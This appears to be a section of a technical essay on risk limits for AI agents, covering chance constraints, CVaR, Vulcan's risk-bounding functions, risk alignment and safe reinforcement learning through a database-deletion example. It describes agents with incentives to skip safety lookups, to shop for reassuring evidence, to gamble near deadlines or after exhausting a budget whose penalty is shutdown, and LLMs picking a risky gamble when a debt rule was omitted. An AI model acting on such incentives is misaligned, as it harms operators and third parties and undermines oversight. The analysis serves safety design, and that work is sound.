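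Every check makes the live data safer but reduces the agent's reward. If the agent refuses the lookup, it destroys live data ten times as often as it would after running it, without ever breaking the rule. The effect does not depend much on rewarding the wrong deletions. If only deleting the test copy earned the reward, the lookup would still reduce the agent's reward by 0.095, though the perfect check would not reduce it at all.

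The recursive remedy has the same problem, because its limit on a single deletion is this running constraint. Under a starting constraint, the agent can always ignore what it has learned and keep following its old policy, which still meets the limit, so free information can never leave it worse off.

Operations researchers encountered this difficulty half a century ago. Decision analysts compare the expected value of sample information, which comes from an imperfect check, with the expected value of perfect information. For an agent that only maximises expected reward, neither value is ever negative, and perfect information is worth at least as much as any sample. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave a chance-constrained example in which both values were negative and perfect information was worth even less than the sample. The database figures only illustrate Blau's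 dilemma. With the name lookup, the order is the reverse of his, since the imperfect check is worth less than the perfect one. The one-sided alarm reproduces his order because it stops fewer deletions than a perfect check would.

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, treated the negative values and their order as two separate parts of the dilemma. They complained that Blau then raised broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics that he only sketched. In 1985, R. Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by giving the decision maker a utility function, and information then behaved normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that this utility function turns the problem into a different one, so the result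 does not refute examples like Blau's. Jagannathan, in *Response* (1987), offered a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on.

*Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) reviews the exchange and uses one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. LaValle's objection seems right for the database agent. A utility function that counts the lost data would give the agent a reason to look, but the agent would then be solving a problem its operator had not set.

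### Avoiding evidence and shopping for it

*Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) explains why evidence can harm an agent when there is a limit on its belief. The expected loss from any one action is a straight-line function of the belief. If the agent is free to take the best action, its expected loss at each belief is the lowest of these lines, which together form a curve that never bends upwards. Evidence spreads the belief around its starting point, and on such a curve the spread can lower the average loss but never raise it. A limit on the belief makes the curve jump, so an agent just below the limit may lose much if evidence carries it across and gain little if evidence moves it the other way.

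Their main example is a manager who has to repair an asset whenever its probability of failure exceeds a threshold set by society, which rates a failure as more costly than she does. While the probability is below the threshold, she would pay up to 14 percent of the repair cost to avoid an inspection. The figure rises to 35 percent in the limiting case where the inspection provides almost no information. They also mention a real environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to reduce the chance that the samples would contradict a computer model predicting success.

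Just above the threshold, the incentive reverses. The same manager would pay up to 35 percent of the repair cost for almost irrelevant data, because about half of the possible results would release her from the duty to repair. An agent under a running limit therefore has a reason to keep looking for reassuring evidence. Suppose the database agent's belief is 0.051, over its limit of 0.05, and it can run as many weak, independent checks as it likes. If it keeps checking until its belief falls to 0.05, it will succeed in about 99.9 percent of runs. Yet the probability of destroying live data falls only from 0.051 to just under 0.05.

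That calculation assumes a correct model of the checks. If an agent treated repeated readings of one misleading name as independent evidence, its estimated risk could fall below the limit while its real risk stayed the same.

The agent has a motive to avoid evidence only when the limit already lets it act without that evidence. With a running limit of 0.01, it may not delete on its prior belief, so the lookup raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.86. An operator can therefore remove the motive to avoid evidence by setting the limit below the risk of acting unchecked, but this strengthens the motive to shop for evidence.

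### CVaR over time

Limits on CVaR have a related problem called time inconsistency. In the earlier example, a reviewer approves one plan in ten. Before approval, plan B (a 0.001 chance of losing 90) has a CVaR of 0.9, slightly below the CVaR of 1 for plan A (a 0.1 chance of losing 1). On approval, plan B's CVaR rises to 9 while plan A's stays at 1. An agent that recalculates CVaR at each stage will therefore submit plan B and then prefer to withdraw it once it is approved.

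One repair is to carry the accumulated cost as part of the state. It relies on another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-z,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold $z$, the agent minimises the expected loss above $z$, which is an ordinary planning problem as long as the agent remembers how much it has lost so far. The planner searches for the best $z$ at the start, and the agent keeps it throughout. In the reviewer example the best threshold is 0, so after an approval the agent compares expected losses of 0.09 for plan B and 0.1 for plan A, and stays with plan B. This makes the agent consistent in the same way as a starting constraint does, but the CVaR of its plan after the approval is ten times what it was at the start.

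The tail fraction can also change along the path, as in a method Chow and colleagues published in 2015. Since rejected plans lose nothing and only a tenth of plans get approved, the worst 1 percent of all runs are the worst 10 percent of approved runs. After an approval, the agent should therefore use the 10 percent level, where plan B again scores 0.9 and plan A scores 1. For a fixed policy, this division of CVaR into later CVaRs is exact.

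Hau and colleagues found in 2023 that some of these decompositions are suboptimal when the planner uses them to choose the policy. Suppose a task leads to one of two equally likely situations, and the agent wants the lowest CVaR at the 50 percent level. In one situation it loses 40 whatever it does. In the other it can either accept a loss of 60 or take a 10 percent chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Taking the chance is better because it gives an overall CVaR of 46 instead of 60. The decomposition returns about 43.3, which no policy can achieve, because it lets the planner use a different action for each tail fraction, while the agent must choose one. If the agent could skip the task for a certain loss of 45, the planner would wrongly choose the task.

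Nested measures avoid both difficulties by applying CVaR at each step to the CVaR of whatever follows. Plan B then scores 9 and plan A scores 1, both before and after the reviewer's decision, so the agent chooses plan A and has no reason to switch later. The score is hard to interpret, however, because plan B's actual CVaR before the decision is only 0.9. A limit on a nested measure can also make information harmful. Suppose destroying live data counts as a loss of 1 and the agent uses CVaR at the 10 percent level. Deleting without looking has a CVaR of 0.5. If the agent looks first but deletes regardless of the reading, its behaviour and losses are otherwise the same, but the nested score doubles to 1. This happens because more than 10 percent of readings are "live" and the CVaR after each of those is 1. Under a limit of 0.5, the agent could always delete if it didn't look, but would have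 to hold back after a "live" reading if it did.

### Ways out

Replacing the limit with a penalty removes the agent's motive to stay ignorant. With a reward of 1 for deleting and a penalty of 20 for destroying live data, the database agent gains from a deletion whenever the probability of a live server is below 0.05. It therefore deletes in the same cases as before, but the value of finding out more is reversed. The name lookup is now worth 0.76 to the agent, the one-sided alarm 0.475 and the perfect check 0.95. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* similarly distinguishes mathematically equivalent models from economically equivalent ones, and argues that replacing costs with chance constraints removes much of a model's practical usefulness. Charnes and Cooper (1983) replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that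 the critics had made an error in their own example.

A designer who has a limit in mind can sometimes work out the penalty it implies. Wets (1996), in *Challenges in stochastic programming*, gives the conversion for simple problems in which a shortage costs a fixed amount per unit. If storing one more barrel of oil costs 2, and a company accepts a shortage in 5 percent of cases, it is acting as though each missing barrel cost $2/0.05=40$. That figure may help managers decide whether 5 percent is the right limit. Wets notes that the conversion applies only to a very restricted class of models. A designer who uses only the penalty also loses the guaranteed bound on risk that was the reason for setting a limit.

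The designer can keep the limit and add a penalty. With a running limit of 0.05 and a penalty $M$ for destroying live data, deleting without looking is worth $1-0.05M$ to the agent, and looking first is worth $0.86-0.005M$. The agent prefers to look once $M$ exceeds about 3.1, far below the 20 needed to replace the limit. This seems to be the best available repair for the database agent. Someone still has to estimate how bad losing the data would be, but a rough estimate is enough to make the agent look first, and the limit still applies if the estimate is too low.

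Operators can also require certain checks, and Pozzi and colleagues note that some building and safety codes already require owners to collect data. For the database agent, the surest way to do this is to have the surrounding software look up the server's name before every delete command, without involving the agent. An agent that has to do the check itself has a reason to do it badly. Even so, a required check helps only with dangers that somebody foresaw. Pozzi and colleagues also consider a rule that would make owners buy any information whose value, computed by an official formula, exceeds its cost, but they expect such a rule to be controversial.

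A similar idea is to limit the policies an agent may use to gather evidence. The designer could choose the checks that most reduce expected harm for the effort they take, fix their number in advance, and apply the running limit only to the decision that follows. The agent could then neither skip a useful lookup nor keep checking until it liked the answer. But a fixed list cannot respond to surprises. If the name suggests "live" and the row count suggests "test", a careful person would look further, while an agent held to two checks would have to decide with a belief of 0.05 or hand the question to somebody else.

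## When should an agent accept more risk, and who decides?

Most of the limits discussed so far don't depend on how much the agent stands to gain. Vulcan, a planner by Ayton and Williams, instead allows a higher probability of failure when the expected reward is higher. They call the function that sets this limit a risk-bounding function.

### A limit that rises with the reward

Vulcan accepts any risk-bounding function $\Delta$ that never decreases and is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the reward grows. With $er(s_0,\pi)$ for the execution risk of policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$, and $g$ for the total reward, the constraint is

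$$er(s_0,\pi)\le\Delta\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid s_0,\pi]\big)$$

A fixed risk budget is the special case in which $\Delta$ is constant. For the database agent, an operator could measure the reward $x$ in hours of staff time saved and choose $\Delta(x)=0.02\,(1-e^{-x/50})$. This permits a risk of 0.0004 for a task that saves 1 hour and 0.0173 for one that saves 100 hours, but never more than 0.02.

Ayton and Williams defend the concave shape by arguing that mission designers are unlikely to prefer a much riskier mission that only slightly improves on an already good one. A limit only partly captures this preference, because Vulcan maximizes expected reward within the limit and ignores differences in risk below it. It would choose saving 101 hours at a risk of 0.017 over saving 100 hours at no risk, because the limit at 101 hours is slightly above 0.017.

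### Testing one history at a time

A limit that depends on the reward makes planning harder. A better reward on one branch of the plan raises the limit for the whole policy, which may then permit more risk on an unrelated branch. Vulcan avoids this by testing each complete history, a sequence of states and actions, separately. If the actions in a history have risks $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the chance of surviving all of them is $S=\prod_i(1-r_i)$. For every history $h$ without a failure, Vulcan requires

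$$\frac{1-S}{S}\le\Delta\big(f(h)\big)$$

Here $f(h)$ is the reward credited to the history. Ayton and Williams recommend summing the expected rewards of its actions, so that one unlikely bad outcome does not rule out a good action. For two actions with a risk of 0.01 each, the left side is 0.0203, slightly more than their combined risk of 0.0199. The difference makes up for the failed histories, which count as zero.

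The average of the left side over all histories equals the policy's execution risk, so if every history passes the test, the execution risk is at most the average of the limits. Because $\Delta$ is concave, that average is no higher than the limit at the average reward, so the policy meets the original constraint. The method therefore requires $\Delta$ to be concave, which is also a claim about what designers want. The planner can delete any action that leads to a failed test and otherwise search as if there were no constraint.

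The test rejects some acceptable policies because it cannot offset danger in one situation against safety in another. Suppose the budget is a constant 0.01, and the agent is equally likely to face a deletion with no risk or one with a risk of 0.018. Always deleting has an overall risk of 0.009, which is within the budget, but the riskier history scores 0.0183 and fails the test. An operator who disliked the rover's behaviour in the cave, where safety after a good sensor report allowed a reckless choice after a bad one, might welcome this restriction.

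Ayton and Williams measured the loss on a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among three gambling machines, any of which may fail and end the game. For games of two to eight actions, the expected reward using the test was at most 3.3 percent below that of the best deterministic policy. Other risk-bounding functions gave losses above 6 percent in a few narrow ranges. With six actions, a full search using the test was 600 times faster than an exact method based on integer programming.

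Vulcan was faster than RAO* only on larger problems. RAO* was about twice as fast for games of up to seven actions. With ten actions, RAO* took 3,516 seconds, while Vulcan always found a complete policy within 310 seconds, at an average loss of 1.2 percent. When it had less time, Vulcan sometimes returned an incomplete policy, which met the risk limit only as far as the search had reached.

A simulated survey vehicle behaved as intended under the rising limit. It went through a narrow gap between two obstacles when its measurements on the way suggested valuable samples nearby, and turned away when they didn't.

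### A cap or a price

Under expected-utility theory, an agent should subtract a penalty for failure from its reward instead of capping the probability of failure. Some planners use such a penalty only as a multiplier to find a plan that meets a given cap, but here the penalty itself determines how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose the company would lose 1,000 hours of staff time if the agent destroyed the live database. The agent has two separate tasks. Clearing an old archive saves 1 hour and has a 0.009 risk of destroying the database. Removing leaked passwords saves 100 hours and has a 0.011 risk.

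| Task | Fixed cap of 0.01 | Price of 1,000 hours | Rising cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the archive | Accept | Refuse (net loss of 8 hours) | Refuse (limit 0.0004) |
| Removing the passwords | Refuse | Accept (net gain of 89 hours) | Accept (limit 0.0173) |

Supporters of a price would say that the fixed cap gets both tasks wrong. It accepts an expected loss of 9 hours to save 1 hour in one task, and gives up a large net gain in the other because the risk is 0.001 too high. They would also object to the rising cap, even though it makes the same choices as the price here. In an example from Ayton and Williams, three actions have rewards of 5, 6 and 10 and risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the limit is 0.004 per unit of reward. The best permitted action is the middle one. Moving from the first action to the middle one gains 100 units of reward per unit of added risk, while moving from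 the middle one to the third gains about 133. At any constant price that justifies the first move, the second is also worthwhile, so no constant price selects the middle action. Ayton and Williams present this as a weakness of penalties, but an expected-utility theorist would blame the limit.

Supporters of a cap reply that the right penalty for a failure may be unknown. If destroying the database would really mean losing 20,000 hours, removing the passwords has an expected loss of 220 hours and saves only 100. A penalty also sets no upper limit on risk. With a penalty of 1,000 hours per failure, an agent that wrongly valued a task at 600 hours would accept a risk of up to 0.6, whereas the rising cap would limit it to 0.02.

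These replies are reasons to keep a cap in case the price is wrong, but they don't show that a cap makes better choices when the price is right. It seems best for the database agent to use both, with the price to decide whether a task is worth its risk and the cap to limit the damage from a bad estimate.

### Gambling before a deadline

An agent that has to reach a threshold by a deadline may rationally prefer a gamble to a safer option, even if the gamble is no better on average. Behavioural ecologists have studied this in small birds, which must eat enough by dusk to survive a winter night. Under the energy-budget rule, which David Stephens formulated in 1981, a bird choosing between two food sources with the same average yield should use the steadier one if that average is enough to survive on, and the more variable one if it is not.

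For example, a bird needs 10 units of food by dusk. Each source's yield is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the steady source and 4 for the variable one. The chance of starving is $\Phi\big((10-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\mu$ is the source's average yield, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Average yield | Survival, steady source | Survival, variable source |
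|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 69% |
| 8 | 2% | 31% |

When the average yield is too low for the bird to survive, the steady source almost guarantees starvation. The variable source gives the bird a better chance of finding enough food. It also makes very poor days more common, but these are no worse for the bird than slightly poor ones, since it starves either way.

Early experiments supported the rule. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a constant number of seeds when they could expect to meet their energy needs and a variable number when they could not. In a 1990 experiment that changed only the temperature, the birds chose the constant option at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, when they needed more energy to stay warm.

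Later evidence was much less consistent. Reviews by Alex Kacelnik with Melissa Bateson in 1996 and with Claire El Mouden in 2013 found little general support for the predicted switch. Many animals avoided variable amounts of food or were indifferent to them, whatever their energy needs. Animals also tended to prefer variable delays before food arrived, which the rule does not explain. The rule is sound as a calculation for an animal that faces a sharp threshold, but it is a poor general description of how animals choose.

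A deadline can put a software agent in the bird's position. If the database agent earns a reward only for finishing within the hour, a reckless deletion in the last minute may be its best option, even though the company would bear the consequences.

### When the agent's losses stop before its principal's

A similar gap can arise whenever an agent has limited resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that act for a principal, the person or organisation that sets the task. The agent has a reserve, such as money or a customer's patience, which grows with gains and shrinks with losses. The task ends when the reserve runs out.

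When an agent that maximises its total reward runs out of reserve, its task ends, and this affects its choices in two opposite ways. The agent would miss all later rewards, which favours safe actions. But it can never lose more than its reserve, which favours gambles, much as limited liability does for the owners of a company. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough reserve takes the action with the highest average reward. With a small reserve, it tends to play safe if much time remains and to gamble if little time remains.

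Their main example is an AI assistant whose reserve is the user's satisfaction. Asking the user for more detail always adds 1. A moderately detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracts 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and otherwise subtracts 100, for an average of 4.5. If satisfaction is at 10 and one exchange remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. The averages for the three options are then 1, 8 and 9, so the assistant gives the very detailed answer. With one exchange left, it would make the same choice at any satisfaction level below 50.

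A heavier penalty does not help. If the worst outcome subtracted a million instead of 100, the assistant would still count it as a loss of 10. The principal could instead raise the reward for asking for more detail, but that reward would have to exceed 9, and the assistant would then also stop giving the moderate answer, even though that answer is best for the principal. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' guarantee that such a reward will work applies only if some alternative action shares no possible outcomes with the one to be avoided. The principal could also make the agent plan further ahead, because an agent that expects many more exchanges has more to lose.

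They also gave language models a coin game with a starting stake of \$1. In each round, a silver coin pays \$1 for certain, and a golden coin wins or loses \$10 with equal probability. The game ends when the money runs out. If losses can't take the player below zero, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of \$6.875 over three rounds, compared with \$6.50 for starting with silver. If the principal has to pay the debts, the gold-first strategy leaves an expected \$1.25, while three silver coins leave \$4.

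Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold in the first round when they could reason at length, and silver when prompted to reason as little as possible. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver. All five started with silver in a ten-round version, where it is the better first choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as a qualitative illustration, and newer models have replaced all five. The models were prompted to seek the highest expected return, without being told who would pay a debt, so gold was a reasonable answer. The danger is that a better reasoner will exploit such an omission more reliably.

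The same problem can arise with a risk budget. Suppose an operator shuts the agent down after it exceeds its budget. An agent with 0.001 left has no reason to prefer a risk of 0.002 to a risk of 0.3, since either leads to a shutdown. Checking each action before it runs, and refusing any whose risk exceeds the remaining budget, would remove this problem.

### Whose tolerance counts?

Even an agent that accounts for every loss needs an attitude to risk, and its user, its developer and the people it might harm may want different ones. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two ways of thinking about such an agent, as a proxy for its user or as an off-the-shelf tool. A proxy represents its user, so it should take the risks its user would take. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results, so its developer can fix its attitude to risk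 or offer a few versions to choose from, as pension providers offer cautious and aggressive funds.

An agent has the strongest reason to follow the user's risk preferences when it speaks or acts in the user's name. Most people are not neutral about risk. In Charles Holt and Susan Laury's experiments, 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, depending on the conditions. Some people also care about the risk itself. A cautious client might feel wronged if a financial adviser secretly gambled their savings, even if the gamble won. Overruling such preferences for the client's own good seems paternalistic.

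However, a user's preferences can conflict. Someone who dislikes short-term losses may also want a secure retirement. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite hypothetical portfolios in which \$10,000 invested in 1970 grew by 2014 to about \$390,000 under a conservative strategy, with a maximum loss of 14 percent, and to \$892,000 under an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44 percent. An agent that always made the cautious choice would follow the user's immediate wishes but might undermine the long-term goal.

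When an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, it could default to caution. Lara Buchak proposes choosing for someone as if they had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle gives too little weight to missed gains. An overly cautious adviser deprives a client of money just as a reckless one does, and counting the loss as much worse than the missed gain already assumes risk aversion. In the database agent's case, it may also be unclear which choice is cautious. Stopping to ask a person protects the live data but leaves any leaked passwords exposed for longer.

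A developer's system may face the same choice many times, which can change how much risk it should take. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably save the one. A developer whose system will face it a hundred times can expect to save 150 people by always gambling, with a chance of less than 0.5 percent of saving fewer than the 100 that the safe choice guarantees. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for its developer or a regulator should be neutral about risk in each case, while one acting for an individual user should be able to be risk averse. Risk neutrality imposes choices that many users would reject, but copying individual caution almost certainly saves fewer people overall.

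The argument for neutrality assumes the cases are independent. If all one hundred gambles succeeded or failed together, the developer would face an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody, and the reasons for caution would apply again. This matters for software agents because many copies of one model may make the same mistake about the same kind of misleading server name.

Harm to third parties is another reason not to leave the choice to the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a self-driving car that speeds because its owner is very averse to being late, which endangers everyone else on the road. Likewise, a company may be willing to risk its live database, but its customers would share the loss without having agreed to the risk. The developer could let the agent follow the user's attitude to risk within fixed bounds, allow small adjustments to a default, or set one attitude for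 everyone. The first option seems right for the database agent, as long as the bounds protect the customers.

Developers have their own legal and commercial interests, so they are not neutral judges of where those bounds should lie. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a few companies could end up setting the risks that millions of people used to choose for themselves, with little democratic control. Lawmakers could set the outer bounds instead, but they would have to decide how much risk is reasonable in very different settings.

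Asking a person to approve each risky action does not fully solve the problem either. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not use last-second approvals to shift liability onto users who lack the time or information to decide. If the database agent asks for permission, it should ask well before the deadline and show the person its evidence about which server it has reached.

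## Can an agent learn how cautious to be?

Most of the planners described so far need a model of the world, and a person usually sets their level of caution. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without a model and learns by acting and receiving rewards. It gradually improves its estimate of each action's return, which is the total reward it will collect from then on, with later rewards discounted. Modern systems usually store these estimates in a neural network. A standard agent picks the action with the highest average return, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of navigation for very small drones, calls this risk-neutral behaviour dangerous for fragile aircraft in unpredictable surroundings.

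### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probability distribution of the return instead of only its average. A common version, the implicit quantile network, takes an observation $s$, an action $a$ and a fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and outputs $Z_\tau(s,a)$, the value that the return will fall below with probability $\tau$. Averaging $Z_\tau(s,a)$ over all values of $\tau$ gives the expected return, while averaging only over values from 0 to $\alpha$ gives the CVaR of the return.

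Bad outcomes are now low returns, so a higher score is better. A smaller $\alpha$ means more caution. Suppose the database agent has learned that deleting returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, while asking a person always returns 3. At $\alpha=1$, deleting scores 4.5, so the agent deletes. At $\alpha=0.5$, deleting scores −1, so the agent asks. A designer can therefore make the agent more cautious by lowering $\alpha$, without retraining the network.

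The learned distribution is based on the agent's behavior in training, so it may be wrong if the agent later becomes more cautious. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) reduces this problem by training one agent across many risk levels. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object that such training usually keeps the risk level fixed for a whole run, whereas a deployed agent may have to change it partway through.

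A smaller $\alpha$ can also make an agent less safe. Zhang and colleagues tested a simulated boat that had to avoid obstacles among whirlpools it could not detect. In the easiest setting, a standard distributional agent reached its goal in 93 percent of runs at $\alpha=1$ but in 31 percent at $\alpha=0.25$. Nearly all the failures were collisions or departures from the permitted area. At $\alpha=0.25$, the agent considers only the worst quarter of outcomes, so it ignores most of what it has learned about which actions work.

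### Automatic Risk Adaptation

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no fixed $\alpha$ suits every situation. They trained an agent in a light south wind to cross a grid with lava, then changed the wind. The safest $\alpha$ was 0.5 in a strong south wind, 0.1 in a north wind and 0.9 in an east wind. In the east wind, the failure rate ranged from 34 to 49 percent across levels of $\alpha$. This is weak evidence, because with only 100 runs per level, ten equally good levels would show a gap of about 15 points by chance.

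Their method sets $\alpha$ again at every step, according to how unfamiliar the agent's situation is. It uses two extra neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output on the situations the agent meets in training. The prediction error $u$ is small for familiar situations and usually large for new ones. After dividing the error by its running average, the agent sets

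$$\alpha=e^{-u}$$

An error of 0 gives $\alpha=1$, an error of 1 gives 0.37 and an error of 2 gives 0.14. The agent loses reward when it fails, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to failure. Those situations remain unfamiliar, which is why the method treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger.

The adaptive agent improved safety most in a simulation of a two-legged robot learning to walk over rough ground. It fell less often than every other agent throughout training. By the end, its failure rate was a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of the rate for agents with a fixed $\alpha$ below 1. However, two of the agents with a fixed $\alpha$ earned somewhat more reward.

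The reported 14 percent improvement in generalisation comes from another task, in which a four-legged robot had to walk with mass and foot friction that varied by up to 20 percent between runs. The adaptive agent's final return was at least 14 percent higher than any other agent's. On a similar task with a hopping robot, it only matched the best agent with a fixed level of caution. Both results measure reward, and the agents trained on variations of the same kind, so the results provide little evidence about safety in new kinds of conditions.

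The designer still has to choose how the error determines $\alpha$. When Schubert and colleagues replaced $e^{-u}$ with $1-u$ or $1-u^2$, the four-legged robot hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps of training with changing dynamics.

### Adaptive drones and DRL-ORA

*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) uses the spread of bad returns as its warning signal, rather than unfamiliarity. It measures this spread as the variance of the returns below the median. When the spread widens, $\alpha$ falls towards 0.1, and when it narrows, $\alpha$ rises towards 1. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 27.5-gram drone that detects obstacles with four laser beams and therefore misses anything between them.

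The rule adjusts $\alpha$ by the change in spread since the previous step. These changes add up, so $\alpha$ depends on how the current spread compares with the spread at take-off. A drone that takes off in a cramped corner would therefore treat the level of danger there as normal.

In real flights among artificial trees, boards and cylinders, the adaptive drone completed all 15 runs without a collision. A drone with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 did too, but it was slower, taking 21.5 seconds on the hardest course compared with the adaptive drone's 18.0. The risk-neutral drone crashed in 5 of its 15 runs. The adaptive rule thus seems to have saved time without making the flights less safe, although a difference in crash rates could easily go undetected in 15 runs.

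*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a third signal, the disagreement among several networks that estimate the same action's value. Networks that have seen plenty of relevant data should agree, so disagreement indicates ignorance more directly than the spread of returns does. For each action in each situation, the method calculates a risk score from these estimates and picks the $\alpha$ for which the score has changed least during training. Wu and colleagues prove that, on average over a long training run, this keeps the risk score almost as stable as the best fixed $\alpha$ chosen in hindsight would. The proof covers only the score's stability, so it gives no limit on how often the agent crashes.

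They also repeated the drone simulations with somewhat different settings. The table gives the results with 12 obstacles, from 100 test runs per agent in the original study and 500 in the repeat. Runs that ended in neither success nor collision timed out.

| Agent | Original: success | Original: collision | Repeat: success | Repeat: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\alpha=1$ | 57% | 41% | 52% | 25% |
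| Fixed $\alpha=0.5$ | 66% | 28% | 48% | 32% |
| Adaptive, by spread of returns | 70% | 15% | 54% | 25% |
| DRL-ORA | – | – | 64% | 28% |

The adaptive drone's large advantage almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues tested it again. It did about as well as the best fixed level, with a success rate of 69 percent against 70 and a collision rate of 6 percent for both. The adaptive rule is still useful, because the designer doesn't have to find the best fixed level by testing.

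DRL-ORA reached the goal more often but did not crash less often, so its gain came from fewer timeouts. With six obstacles, it succeeded in 81 percent of runs and crashed in 13 percent. Another method, which switches between optimistic and pessimistic estimates, succeeded in 78 percent and crashed in 5 percent, so an operator who cares most about avoiding crashes would prefer it.

### Optimism against caution

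An agent that is still learning has a reason to try actions it knows little about. Suppose a robot has one route it knows well and another it has never used. If it assumes the unknown route is good, it will try it and either find a better route or learn that the route is bad. This policy, called optimism in the face of uncertainty, helps an agent learn quickly. A cautious robot would avoid the unknown route because it might crash there, and would never find out whether it was better.

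Automatic Risk Adaptation has this problem. When the four-legged robot trained with constant mass and friction, some runs did far better than others. In the worse runs, $\alpha$ stayed low and the robot explored too little, so it never became familiar with the situations that made it cautious.

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the right balance depends on the task. In a cart-pole balancing task, a hand-made schedule that started at $\alpha=0.1$, rose to 0.9 and then returned to 0.1 beat every fixed level they tried. In a packing problem with no randomness and nothing to crash into, $\alpha=1$ was clearly better than 0.1. On the drone task, DRL-ORA itself started with little caution and became more cautious once its networks' outputs differed strongly.

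A designer can avoid much of the conflict by letting the agent explore in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and making it cautious only when it is deployed. Zhang and colleagues do this by giving random weights to different parts of the return distribution during training, with less variation as training goes on. The deployed agent scores each action using the most pessimistic weights within a set distance of equal weights. In the hardest boat setting, it succeeded in 87 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent for a standard risk-neutral agent. But the same network reached 83 percent without the added caution, and a 4-point difference could be chance in 150 runs, so most of the benefit probably came from the varied training.

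This separation works only as well as the simulator covers the dangers of the real world. Liu and colleagues trained their drones entirely in simulation, then put them in front of a U-shaped obstacle, which they had probably rarely encountered in training. Every agent, including the adaptive one, got stuck in its corner. The conflict also returns if the agent keeps learning after deployment, because its experiments then have real consequences.

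An agent can also learn from records of what others have done. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train a ship-navigation agent on historical traffic data, including some from the Singapore Strait, where nobody would let a learning agent practise. The agent takes no risks while it learns, but it has little evidence about manoeuvres that no crew in the records attempted.

### Limits that hold on average

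In the methods above, $\alpha$ changes how the agent ranks its actions but does not limit how much harm it may do. Constrained reinforcement learning adds such a limit. The agent receives a cost signal as well as a reward, and must maximize its average return while keeping its average total cost within a budget.

The usual solution is a multiplier on cost, as in the dual method for planning, but the training program has to estimate the costs from the agent's experience. As with the rover in the cave, a limit on the average lets safe runs make up for dangerous ones. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports this with a simulated double pendulum, which the agent had to balance while avoiding unsafe angles. Agents trained with average limits favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so they met the limit on average but broke it in many runs.

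Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", instead includes the remaining budget in the state the agent observes. It updates the budget as the recursively constrained POMDP does, but deducts actual costs instead of each action's expected cost. If the budget falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty at every step. The agent can then learn to act boldly when it has plenty of budget left and carefully when it has little. The method changes only the training environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues also trained a single agent with random budgets between 5 and 100, and it could work under different budgets without retraining.

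The paper tests the Sauté method on a single-pendulum task with three learning algorithms, running each of five trained agents per algorithm 100 times. None of these agents exceeded the budget, whereas agents trained with multipliers sometimes did. The paper describes this as safety with probability one, but 500 runs per algorithm without a violation show at best that the rate is below about 0.6 percent. In a harder navigation task, the Sauté agents exceeded the budget in a few runs and the multiplier agents did so regularly. A limit on the CVaR of the worst 1 percent of runs also left many violations.

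The proof of safety requires an infinite penalty, but training needs a finite one, which cannot guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but raising it to 10,000 or more led to extra violations, probably because of numerical errors. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

### Random costs and hidden states

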